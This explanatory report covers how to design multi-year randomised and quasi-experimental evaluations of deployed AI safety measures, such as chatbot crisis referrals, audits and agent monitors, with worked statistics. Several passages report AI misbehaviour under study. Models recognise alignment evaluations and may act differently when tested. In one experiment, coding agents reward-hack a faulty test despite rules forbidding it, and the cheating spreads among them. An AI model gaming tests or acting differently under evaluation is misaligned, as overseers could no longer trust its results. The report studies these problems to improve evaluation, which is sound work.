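# Designing multi-year evaluations of deployed AI safety measures that can influence regulation

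## Testing a safety measure in use, and how it differs from testing a model

A multi-year evaluation of an AI safety measure follows the measure for several years after people start using it and estimates how much harm it prevents. Here, a safety measure is any safeguard, practice or legal duty meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Examples include chatbot messages that point suicidal users to a helpline, age checks, software that monitors AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), outside audits of AI developers, and the legal duties of those developers. The results help regulators decide which measures to require, keep or drop, since a measure can cost money and annoy users without protecting anyone.

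Researchers in medicine, economics and psychology have long run experiments on people. AI evaluators have much less experience of this, and most of their work tests models rather than the people who use them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for experiments on people, describes the evaluation of advanced AI as a field with virtually no established best-practice standards.

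### Three questions about one crisis safeguard

For example, a chatbot might try to direct users in crisis to human help. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checks the conversation for signs of suicidal thinking. If it finds any, the chatbot gives a helpline number and urges the user to talk to somebody. Many people could see such a message. NPR (2026) estimated from OpenAI's data that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT every week.

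Testers can check whether the model underlying this chatbot is dangerous, for instance by posing as a desperate user to see whether it will describe methods of suicide. They can also test the safeguard by writing conversations, some with warning signs, and counting how often the chatbot responds as its developer intends. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that one update cut the responses that fell short of this standard by 65 to 80 percent. For suicide-related conversations, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliant responses rose from 77 to 91 percent.

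These figures count replies. They don't show whether fewer people hurt themselves than would have without the safeguard. A perfect reply may change nothing, because the user reads it and closes the app, or would have rung the helpline anyway. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make the same point about predictive systems in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They argue that using an accurate predictor can fail to improve the outcomes it predicts, because the effect also depends on how people and institutions respond.

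A safeguard can pass every laboratory test and still do very little if the people it is for don't know about it or haven't switched it on. In May 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Contact, an optional feature that alerts a person the user has named in advance if ChatGPT detects a serious risk. An NPR reporter who regularly uses ChatGPT had never seen a notice about it, and neither had a colleague who opened a new account to check. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

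### What would have happened anyway

Claiming that a safeguard reduced harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened to the same people without it. Researchers call this second, unobserved outcome the counterfactual.

Write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the safeguard on and Y(0) for the same person's outcome with it off, where 1 means serious self-harm within 30 days and 0 means none. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals −1 if the safeguard prevents the harm, 0 if it makes no difference, and +1 if it brings about harm that would not otherwise have occurred (a clumsy referral might cut off a conversation that was calming someone down). Nobody can observe this difference for any single person, since each person lives through only one of the two versions. A study can estimate the average over many people:

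E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The E stands for the average over the population. A value of −0.002 means 20 fewer cases per 10,000 people.

Comparing harm before and after a safeguard is introduced can give a wrong estimate of its effect, as the invented examples below show. All figures are cases of self-harm per 10,000 users whom the classifier flags in a month.

| Background trend | Before | After, safeguard on | After, had it stayed off | Before-and-after change | True effect |
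|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already falling | 100 | 80 | 80 | −20 | 0 |
| Harm falling faster | 100 | 80 | 70 | −20 | +10 |
| Harm rising | 100 | 110 | 140 | +10 | −30 |

The company sees only the "before" and "safeguard on" figures, so it would announce the same success for a useless safeguard as for a harmful one, and might withdraw a safeguard that prevented 30 cases.

A new model, the school calendar or news coverage of a suicide could change the background trend, and so could a change in measurement. Suppose the company makes its classifier more sensitive, so that it flags the same 10,000 people as before, with their 100 cases, plus 5,000 people in milder distress, with 10 cases. The rate of cases among flagged people falls from 1 percent to 0.73 percent, but nobody is safer. Following the same individuals over time does not solve the problem either, because a classifier flags people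 at their worst moments, and many of them would feel better a week later without any help.

### Letting chance decide

In a randomised trial, a company might switch the safeguard on for a random half of its users. Apart from the safeguard, the two halves will differ only by chance, even in things nobody recorded. News events and model updates affect both halves. The half without the safeguard therefore provides an estimate of the missing counterfactual, and the difference between the two halves' average outcomes estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

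Where nobody can randomise, researchers use quasi-experiments, which estimate an effect from differences in timing, place or eligibility that the researchers did not assign. If one state requires the crisis message from January and its neighbour does not, they can compare how harm changed in each. The estimate depends on the assumption that harm would have changed by the same amount in both states without the requirement.

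An early trial of a measure similar to the crisis safeguard took place on Koko, an app where users post about stressful situations and others reply. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (2019), analysed 39,450 people who signed up in August and September 2017. The app's server randomly assigned each new account to one of two versions. Classifiers then flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators reviewing the doubtful cases. All of these users saw a list of crisis services. The treatment version also asked how likely they were to use those services. Users who answered "not likely" could read short messages about common worries, such as the fear that calling would bring the police.

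Some hours later, the app asked participants whether they had used any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9 percent of the treatment group said yes, against 39.8 percent of the control group. Since everybody got the referral, the nine-point gap measures the effect of the extra persuasion, and the effect of the referral itself remains unknown. This compromise is common because few people would agree to withhold a helpline number from someone in crisis for an experiment.

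About a fifth of the treatment group said they were "very likely" to use the services, and so skipped the persuasive messages. Jaroszewski and colleagues still counted them as treated in order to estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned a measure whether or not a person receives or obeys it. Dropping people who never received the measure would undo the random assignment, because people who take up a measure differ from people who don't.

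Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who have never spoken of their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to sign up for Trusted Contact. Users who do sign up could therefore have fewer crises than those who don't, even if the feature had no effect. Suppose a company offers it to a random 10,000 users, of whom 100 would otherwise harm themselves. One in ten signs up, those who sign up have the same risk as everyone else, and the feature halves their risk. Cases among them fall from 10 to 5, and cases in the whole group fall from 100 to 95, so the intention-to-treat effect is a 5 percent reduction. This is the relevant number for a regulator considering whether to make companies offer the feature, because a law can't make users sign up.

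### Four ways for a result to mislead

Methodologists group a study's weaknesses by four kinds of validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts to AI. The Koko trial provides an example of each.

Construct validity is the match between what researchers measured and what they care about. Koko's users reported whether they had contacted a service, with a median delay of about 11 hours. Contacting a service is a plausible step towards safety, but the trial has no data on self-harm.

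Internal validity concerns whether the measure caused the difference. Randomisation helps establish this, but attrition, the loss of participants before the final measurement, can undermine it. Only 41 percent of Koko's flagged users answered the follow-up, and those who did not were slightly more likely to be at high risk (50.6 against 45.8 percent). If everyone who did not answer is counted as not having used a service, the result shrinks to 20.5 against 16.1 percent. Response rates in the two groups were nearly equal, which is reassuring, but different sorts of people may still have failed to answer in each. Trials involving AI face further threats, such as a model update halfway through or control-group members turning to another chatbot.

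External validity is how far a result holds for other systems, people, places or times. Koko was an anonymous peer-support app whose users averaged 18 years old in a separate survey, so a result from Koko may not hold for a middle-aged man who has long conversations with a chatbot in 2026.

Statistical validity is the extent to which the data support the conclusion. The Koko difference had a p-value of 0.02, meaning that if the messages had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifty. This meets the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the 0.005 that the guidelines set for novel causal claims. Statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, is a harder requirement to meet when the outcome is harm itself. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in self-harm from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, a trial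 needs roughly 35,000 flagged users in each group at the 0.05 threshold and about 59,000 at 0.005, compared with about 800 for Koko.

### Why tests before release cannot settle it

A trial of medical advice by Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, is the best evidence against assuming that some benefit follows if a model recognises a crisis and gives the right advice. A developer might rely on that assumption to argue that good enough testing before release makes testing in use unnecessary.

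Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people in the UK played the patient. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They had to name a likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that the models, given the full scenario and working alone, named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and a correct course of action in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent and 44.2 percent of cases, no better than the control group. They may have been worse at naming the condition, because Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people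 who used search engines succeeded over 40 percent of the time.

The model's knowledge was lost in its conversations with participants. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports that participants often did not know what information the model needed, that small changes in wording produced very different answers, and that users struggled to tell good advice from bad when a reply contained both. Lumley (2026), in *Medical chatbots*, highlights a scenario based on a bleed around the brain. One participant stressed how suddenly the headache had come on, and the chatbot told them to call an ambulance. Another left that out and was told to lie down in a dark room, which is advice suited to a migraine. Lumley, a biostatistician, adds that doctors have to learn to draw out such details, and that a chatbot could in principle learn to do the same.

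The three models are well behind those of late 2026, and the patients were acting, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a sick person would get from a chatbot today. The gap between the model's performance alone and with a person is still relevant, because a crisis safeguard also depends on what a frightened person chooses to type and what they do after reading the reply. Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. Bean and colleagues found that they also failed to predict how real people would fare.

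A second problem with testing is that the model may recognise the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. In separate work, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish AISI's evaluation scenarios from real use when prompted to.

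A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently, but Anthropic's own audit provides some evidence that suspicion affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the company's system card that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The share was 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Until someone does, a tester who sees a chatbot handle a staged suicidal conversation well cannot be sure that it would treat a real one the same way. A trial on live users largely avoids this problem because the conversations are real.

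Tests are also short, and they describe one version of a system. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said the company was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations and to carry them over from one chat to the next. In a later update, OpenAI described recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a test result holds until the next update, and would start to go out of date at once if the model kept learning from its users.

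### Why the study has to last for years

A trial on live users could still be too short to detect harms that develop slowly. Existing trials of chatbot use have run for about a month, which is long enough to learn whether people click on a helpline link. But a person who confides in a chatbot every night may drift away from friends over a year or two, and a safeguard that interrupts only acute crises would not prevent that. The safeguard might even make the chatbot feel safe enough to rely on.

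Users also adapt. Someone who dislikes the crisis message can learn which words trigger it and avoid them, or move to an app without one. The classifier then flags fewer people, so the company's statistics improve while the risk goes undetected. Adaptation can also help. Someone who ignored the helpline number five times may call it the sixth time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to define and measure an algorithm's effect on people who encounter it repeatedly.

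A safeguard's effect can also fade as people get used to it. A message that startles someone into calling for help the first time may go unnoticed by the tenth. Suppose the safeguard prevents 30 cases of self-harm in its first month, then a third fewer each month than the month before. Over a year it prevents about 89. An analyst who measured only the first month and multiplied by twelve would have told the regulator to expect 360.

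## Randomising a safety measure across users, companies or regions

Anyone planning a randomised trial has to decide whether to randomise the safeguard itself, its start date, or only an invitation to try it. They also have to choose between randomising individual users and randomising whole schools, regions or companies. A trial that randomises individual users can detect small effects, but its results can be wrong if users influence one another. Randomising whole companies avoids much of that problem, but there may be too few companies for the trial to be informative.

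### One user at a time

The simplest design switches the safeguard on for a random half of users. The number of users each half needs is

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of harm without the safeguard and p₂ is the rate with it. The normal curve gives a zα of 1.96 for the usual 0.05 threshold and a zβ of 0.84 for 80 percent power, so the first bracket squared is about 7.85. In the earlier example, where self-harm falls from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, the square bracket is 0.0178. Dividing by 0.002² gives about 4,460, and multiplying by 7.85 gives the 35,000 flagged users per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, testing a safeguard half as effective takes about four times as many users, and most trials are too small to detect effects on much rarer harms.

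In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used this design to test a safety measure on Reddit. With the moderators of seven large communities, they invited users who had just had a toxic comment removed to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. The 893 people who agreed were then randomly assigned to a conversation or to a control group without one. Some versions of the chatbot told stories or cited the community's rules. Later versions opened with a broader question, such as what the person had done online that they weren't proud of.

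With the later versions of the chatbot, 34 percent of conversations included some self-reflection, and a few people promised to do better. But over the four weeks after the removed comment, the researchers found no significant difference from the control group in how toxic people's comments were or how often moderators removed them. People who had reflective conversations didn't improve more than the others either. A developer who had graded only the conversations might have concluded that the chatbot worked.

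The trial could have missed a modest effect because it divided fewer than 900 people among seven groups in two waves. Its results also apply only to the 12 percent of invited users who agreed to take part. Randomising after people consent makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't measure the effect on those who refuse, and people who ignore such an invitation may well be the ones a platform most wants to reach.

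*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour in a two-week field study of 45 frequent chatbot users. A browser extension flagged replies that looked, for example, overconfident or flattering. Nearly all the users reported greater awareness of AI harms. The researchers found no clear change in behaviour, but with 45 users they could have detected only a large one.

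### When users affect each other

Comparing treated with untreated users works only if treating one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Researchers call such effects interference. If a chatbot persuaded half of all Reddit users to stop insulting people, the other half would have fewer insults to answer and would become more polite too, so a trial comparing the two halves would underestimate the benefit. The 893 people in the Reddit trial were too few to change communities with up to 37 million members, so the problem would appear only when a platform tested the chatbot on a large share of its users.

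Interference can also make a useless measure look effective. Suppose a safeguard blocks scammers from half of a platform's users, and the scammers turn to the other half. Fraud falls from 100 cases to 50 in the protected half and rises from 100 to 150 in the unprotected half. Evaluators comparing the two halves would conclude that the safeguard prevents two-thirds of fraud, although the total hasn't changed.

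AI agents that share their work can strongly affect each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks. Honest agents failed the test or reported the fault, while cheating agents wrote code that produced the faulty test's expected answer. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

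Part of that gap could have another cause, because Vaid planted only the first cheater and did not randomise which other agents had cheating neighbours. Neighbouring agents see much of the same material, which could itself lead them to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did after seeing an empty record. The experiments in which Vaid controlled what the agents saw provide better evidence that cheating spreads. Adding one accepted cheat to a team's shared record raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Cheating did not spread in every model or on every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the network experiment.

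Vaid also tried something close to a safety measure by having planted honest agents in some networks post warnings that the test was faulty. After three rounds, 12 percent of agents in those networks were cheating, compared with 30 percent in networks where the honest agents stayed silent. If an evaluator instead gave the warning to a random half of the agents in every network, and those agents passed it on, cheating would fall in both halves. The evaluator would find almost no difference between them and might drop a measure that cuts cheating by more than half.

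*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way effects spread. If agents influence each other within a network, evaluators should randomise whole networks.

An evaluator who wants to measure the spillover itself can randomise twice. They first randomly assign each network to have none, half or all of its agents warned, then randomly pick which agents to warn in the half-warned networks. Comparing unwarned agents in those networks with agents in networks where nobody was warned gives the spillover. Comparing fully warned networks with unwarned ones gives the effect of warning everyone, which a regulator needs to know before requiring the measure.

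### Whole groups at a time

Cluster randomisation assigns the measure to groups such as schools, regions or networks of agents, and compares outcomes between the treated and untreated groups. It needs more people, because members of a group tend to resemble each other and each extra member adds less information. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the share of the total variation in the outcome that comes from differences between groups.

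In a version of the crisis safeguard trial that randomises regions, each region has 2,000 flagged users and ρ is 0.0005. At a base rate of 1 percent, this value of ρ means that a typical region's rate is about 0.2 percentage points above or below the average. The correction is 1 + 1,999 × 0.0005, or almost exactly 2, so each arm needs 70,000 users (35 regions) instead of 35,000.

Adding users to each region helps little. With 20,000 flagged users per region, the correction rises to 11, and the trial needs 385,000 users, or 20 regions, per arm. The trial needs at least 18 regions per arm however many users each region has, because the number required falls towards 35,000 × ρ, which is 17.5. Vaid faced a similar limit. Cheating reached 34 percent of agents in networks with randomly placed links and 26 percent in tightly clustered ones. Although the agents made 9,167 submissions, there were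 so few networks that the experiment had little power to tell whether the difference was real.

Cluster trials can also fail when people get around the rules of their assigned cluster. If only some regions require age checks, teenagers there can avoid them by using software that hides their location. This makes the regions more alike and shrinks the measured effect.

### Six developers

Some measures, such as outside audits, apply to a whole company and can't be randomised across its users. A trial of audits would have to randomise developers, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

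Suppose three of six AI developers are chosen at random for audits, and two years later those three have the lowest rates of serious incidents. There are 20 equally likely ways to choose three developers out of six. If audits made no difference, the chance of picking the three best performers was therefore 1 in 20, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05. This is the lowest p-value the design can produce, even if the audits prevented every incident. A two-sided test, which also counts equally extreme results against audits, doubles it to 0.10.

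| Developers, split evenly | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 924 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

To meet the guidelines' stricter significance threshold of 0.005, a trial would need at least ten developers for a one-sided test and twelve for a two-sided one.

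Randomisation also often fails to make such small groups comparable, because it balances them only on average over many draws and a trial has one. If six developers are split into two groups of three, there is a 40 percent chance that the two largest land in the same group, and company size could then explain any difference in results. The researchers could instead match the developers into three similar pairs and toss a coin within each pair. This improves the balance but allows only eight possible assignments, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value rises to 0.125.

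Randomising within each company is better when the measure allows it. For example, a developer could turn on a monitor for AI agents in a random half of its customers' accounts. If six developers did this, researchers would have six separate trials, each with thousands of accounts, and could check whether the results agree.

### Different starting dates

In a staggered rollout, everyone eventually gets the measure, but in a random order. Each month, the analyst compares groups that have already started with groups that are still waiting. Regulators may find this easier to defend than a permanent control group, and they often can't introduce a rule everywhere at once anyway.

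Staggering the start dates in random order also gets more information from a small number of companies. If six developers start one at a time, there are 720 possible orders, compared with 20 ways to split them into two equal groups, and the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.001. But with only six developers, a lawsuit or a bad model release at one of them could still affect the results more than the measure does.

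In the simplest staggered rollout, some people start immediately and the rest start at a later date. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes such a trial at a London health service. People waiting for talking therapy had a two-in-three chance of getting the mental health chatbot Wysa straight away, and the researchers followed everyone for 12 weeks. Approvals and site setup took longer than planned while the funding end date stayed fixed, which left 4.5 months for recruitment instead of seven. A rollout with six start dates has more deadlines that delays like these could cause it to miss.

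In a staggered rollout, groups with and without the measure can be compared only until the last group starts using it. If six developers start one at a time, three months apart, that happens after 15 months. A five-year study would have to space the start dates much further apart or withhold the measure from some users for longer.

A subtler error occurs if the effect changes over time. Suppose a safeguard prevents 30 cases of self-harm a month when it is new and 20 a month later. Developer A starts using it in January and developer B in June. When B starts, harm there falls by 30 cases a month, while harm at A rises by 10 as its safeguard weakens. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B would conclude that B's safeguard prevents 40 cases a month, a third more than it does. The analyst can avoid this by comparing B only with developers that haven't started yet.

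Companies waiting their turn can also spoil the comparison by acting early. A developer that knows it must introduce a safeguard next year may introduce it now, and the measured effect will then be too small.

### Keeping a small group without the measure

A company can launch a safeguard for most users but withhold it from a small random group for several years. Comparing this holdback group with everyone else shows whether the effect lasts, which a two-week test before launch cannot show.

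The holdback group can be fairly small if the other group is large. In the crisis example, a trial with equal groups leaves 35,000 flagged users without the safeguard. If 95 percent of users have it, the holdback group needs only about 20,000 flagged users, with about 385,000 in the other group.

The company can learn more by giving the safeguard to a random part of the holdback group each year. By the third year it could compare, in the same month, users who have seen the crisis message for years, users who have just started seeing it, and users who have never seen it. If the message works on users who have just started seeing it but not on those who have seen it for years, people have probably become used to it. If it works on neither group, a change in the model or in the users' lives is the more likely cause.

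Holdback groups become less useful for comparison over time. Some users open a second account that has the safeguard or hear about it from friends, and others leave the app. If some users switch apps because the crisis message annoys them, those who remain in the treated group will be unusually tolerant of it, so researchers need to follow everyone they originally assigned, including those who left. Managers may close the holdback group once early results look good. Leaving people in crisis without help also raises ethical objections. A company could address some of these objections by holding back only an addition to an existing safeguard, as the Koko trial did with its persuasive messages.

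### Random invitations

When a safety feature is optional, as Trusted Contact is, evaluators can randomise who is invited to use it instead of who has access to it. OpenAI could keep the feature available to everyone, show a prominent invitation to a random half of its users, and compare the two halves.

Suppose 2 percent of users sign up without an invitation and 12 percent do with one. Over the study, 99 of every 10,000 uninvited users harm themselves, and 94 of every 10,000 invited ones. The intention-to-treat effect of the invitation is 5 fewer cases per 10,000 people. To estimate the effect of the feature on those who signed up because of the invitation, divide by the difference in sign-ups:

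(0.0094 − 0.0099) ÷ (0.12 − 0.02) = −0.005

That is 50 fewer cases per 10,000 people, ten times the effect of the invitation.

The calculation assumes that the invitation affects harm only by getting people to sign up. This could easily be false, because an invitation to name someone you trust might prompt you to ring that person the same evening, and the benefit of the call would be counted as an effect of the feature. The calculation also assumes that the invitation doesn't put off anyone who would otherwise have signed up. The result applies only to people whom an invitation can persuade, not to those who would refuse regardless.

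A trial that randomises invitations to use a safety feature would need about 600,000 users per group to detect the difference between 99 and 94 cases per 10,000. If researchers could assign the feature directly and it halved a risk of 1 percent, they would need about 4,700 per group. If a better invitation persuaded twice as many people to sign up, the invitation trial would need roughly a quarter as many users.

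### What the longer chatbot trials found

The Reddit trial is unusual because it tested a safety measure for as long as a month. Most long randomised trials of chatbots have tested a product or one of its features, but they still show what trials of this length can detect.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent less time with other people. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show that the chatbot caused either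 change. The researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk, and loneliness may have led them to talk for longer. Participants assigned a voice chatbot were less lonely than those assigned text after the researchers adjusted for time spent. However, the assignment itself affected time spent, which was 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. People who talk for six minutes a day by text may differ from those who do so by voice, so the adjustment loses some of the protection that randomisation gives against such differences.

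Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed over three million real conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. A trial of a safeguard for such people would have to recruit heavy users deliberately, because very few ordinary volunteers are heavy users.

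In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or, in the control group, playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on social health. However, a trial of that size could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.4 would be a substantial change in how connected people feel.

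*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, which gave more precise results. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and participants talked to it every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4 points. The warmer versions also improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

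After four weeks, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health. The estimated effect was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a meaningful average effect over that period is very unlikely. But people who had the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over time. A company that tested for only one day would have seen that people liked the warmer versions but missed this growing sadness. The trial compared kinds of chatbot with each other. To estimate the effect of talking to a chatbot at all, Kirk and colleagues used a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation, but they did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

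Longer trials are possible. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 distressed students in Israel to a therapy chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Students with the chatbot scored about two points lower than those on the waiting list on an anxiety scale that runs to 21, both at 12 weeks and three months later. Kai also has a safeguard in which software flags signs of acute distress for clinicians to review. But everyone in the chatbot group had this safeguard and nobody else did, so the trial can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the product. To measure the safeguard's effect, researchers would have to vary it among people who all use Kai.

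About 64 percent of the students completed the final survey, in nearly equal proportions across the three groups. Over longer periods, surveys can lose far more people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study without randomisation, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached only 439 (37 percent) about a year later. At that rate, 14 percent of participants would remain after two years. Foote and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reading participants' public comments and the moderators' logs, which didn't require anyone to answer a survey.

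## Comparing places and dates when a measure cannot be randomised

A state law usually applies to every company and user in the state from the same day. Legislatures don't choose at random who it covers, so researchers have to look for a comparison in states without such a law, in the years before it began, or among people who only just fall outside it. The four main methods for doing this all estimate what would have happened without the law, and each relies on an assumption that an evaluator can partly check but never prove.

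### States with and without a rule

Difference-in-differences compares the change in places that adopt a measure with the change in places that don't. Suppose some states require chatbots to show a crisis message. Over the next year, reports of serious harm fall from 40 to 30 per 100,000 users in those states, and from 42 to 38 elsewhere. The estimated effect is the first change minus the second:

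(30 − 40) − (38 − 42) = −6

In a before-and-after comparison, the rule would have appeared to prevent 10 reports per 100,000 users. Comparing the two groups only after the rule began would have given an estimate of 8, because the adopting states already had slightly less harm.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, reports in the adopting states would also have fallen by 4, to 36. The two groups can start at different levels, but evaluators have to decide whether to assume that reports would have changed by the same number or the same percentage in both. The choice hardly matters here, since an equal percentage fall would have taken the adopting states to 36.2. If they had started at 80, assuming the same number would predict 76 reports, and assuming the same percentage would predict 72.4.

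Researchers check the parallel-trends assumption by comparing the two groups over several periods before the rule. If harm was already falling faster in the adopting states, the estimate is suspect. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, turn this check into a formal test, but they stress that nobody can test whether trends after adoption would have stayed parallel without the rule. This is a concern for safety laws because legislators often act after a run of shocking cases, when harm is unusually high and likely to fall anyway.

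### When states adopt at different dates

States rarely adopt a rule all at once. The traditional approach is to put every state and year into one regression:

Y_it = α_t + c_i + βD_it + ε_it

Here Y_it is harm in state i in year t, α_t captures whatever affects all states in that year, c_i captures lasting differences between states, and ε_it is random error. D_it is 1 if state i has the rule in year t and 0 if it doesn't, so analysts read β as the rule's effect. With two groups and one start date, β is the difference-in-differences estimate. With several start dates, β can be biased for the same reason as the estimate from a staggered trial that uses early starters as controls, and can even have the wrong sign.

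In the invented example below, each state would have 40 cases of harm every year without the rule. The rule prevents 2 cases in its first year and 8 in its second, as companies get better at applying it. One state adopts it in year 2 and the other in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 40 | 38 | 32 |
| Late adopter | 40 | 40 | 38 |

The regression averages two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, harm falls by 2 in the early state and stays level in the late one, which gives the correct first-year effect of −2. Between years 2 and 3, harm falls by 2 in the late state and by 6 in the early one, so the late state's new rule appears to add 4 cases. The average of −2 and +4 is +1, so an analyst would conclude that the rule causes harm, although it reduced harm in both states in every year it was in force.

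The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that β is always a weighted average of two-group comparisons like these. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) sets out his result and explains why β becomes unreliable when effects vary and start dates differ. Economists call the faulty comparisons, like the second in the example, "forbidden comparisons". According to the survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), β is still a sensible average if effects differ between places but stay constant over time. The survey describes constant effects as often implausible, and the effect of a crisis message would change as users learned to ignore it. In an analysis of US minimum wage increases, *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) reports that forbidden comparisons pulled the overall estimate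 below the one from clean comparisons.

Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each group of adopters in each year. For places that adopted in year g, the effect in year t is

ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | adopted in year g] − E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | never adopted]

ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", and g − 1 is the last year before adoption. If the example also includes a third state, where harm stays at 40 and no rule ever starts, the formula correctly gives effects of −2 and −8 for the early adopter's first and second years, and −2 for the late adopter's first year. Averaging these by time since adoption would show a regulator that the rule works better in its second year. Places still waiting to adopt can also serve as controls, as in a staggered trial, but without the third state nobody could estimate the second-year effect.

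This method fixes the averaging, but it still relies on parallel trends. When Callaway and Sant'Anna applied it to teenage employment in US states between 2001 and 2007, they found that minimum wage increases reduced employment, while a traditional regression with regional controls showed no such effect. However, their test rejected parallel trends, and they advised readers to treat the finding with care.

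### What state chatbot laws allow

US states have begun to regulate chatbots on different dates. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states with such laws by June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that all the laws it reviewed require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

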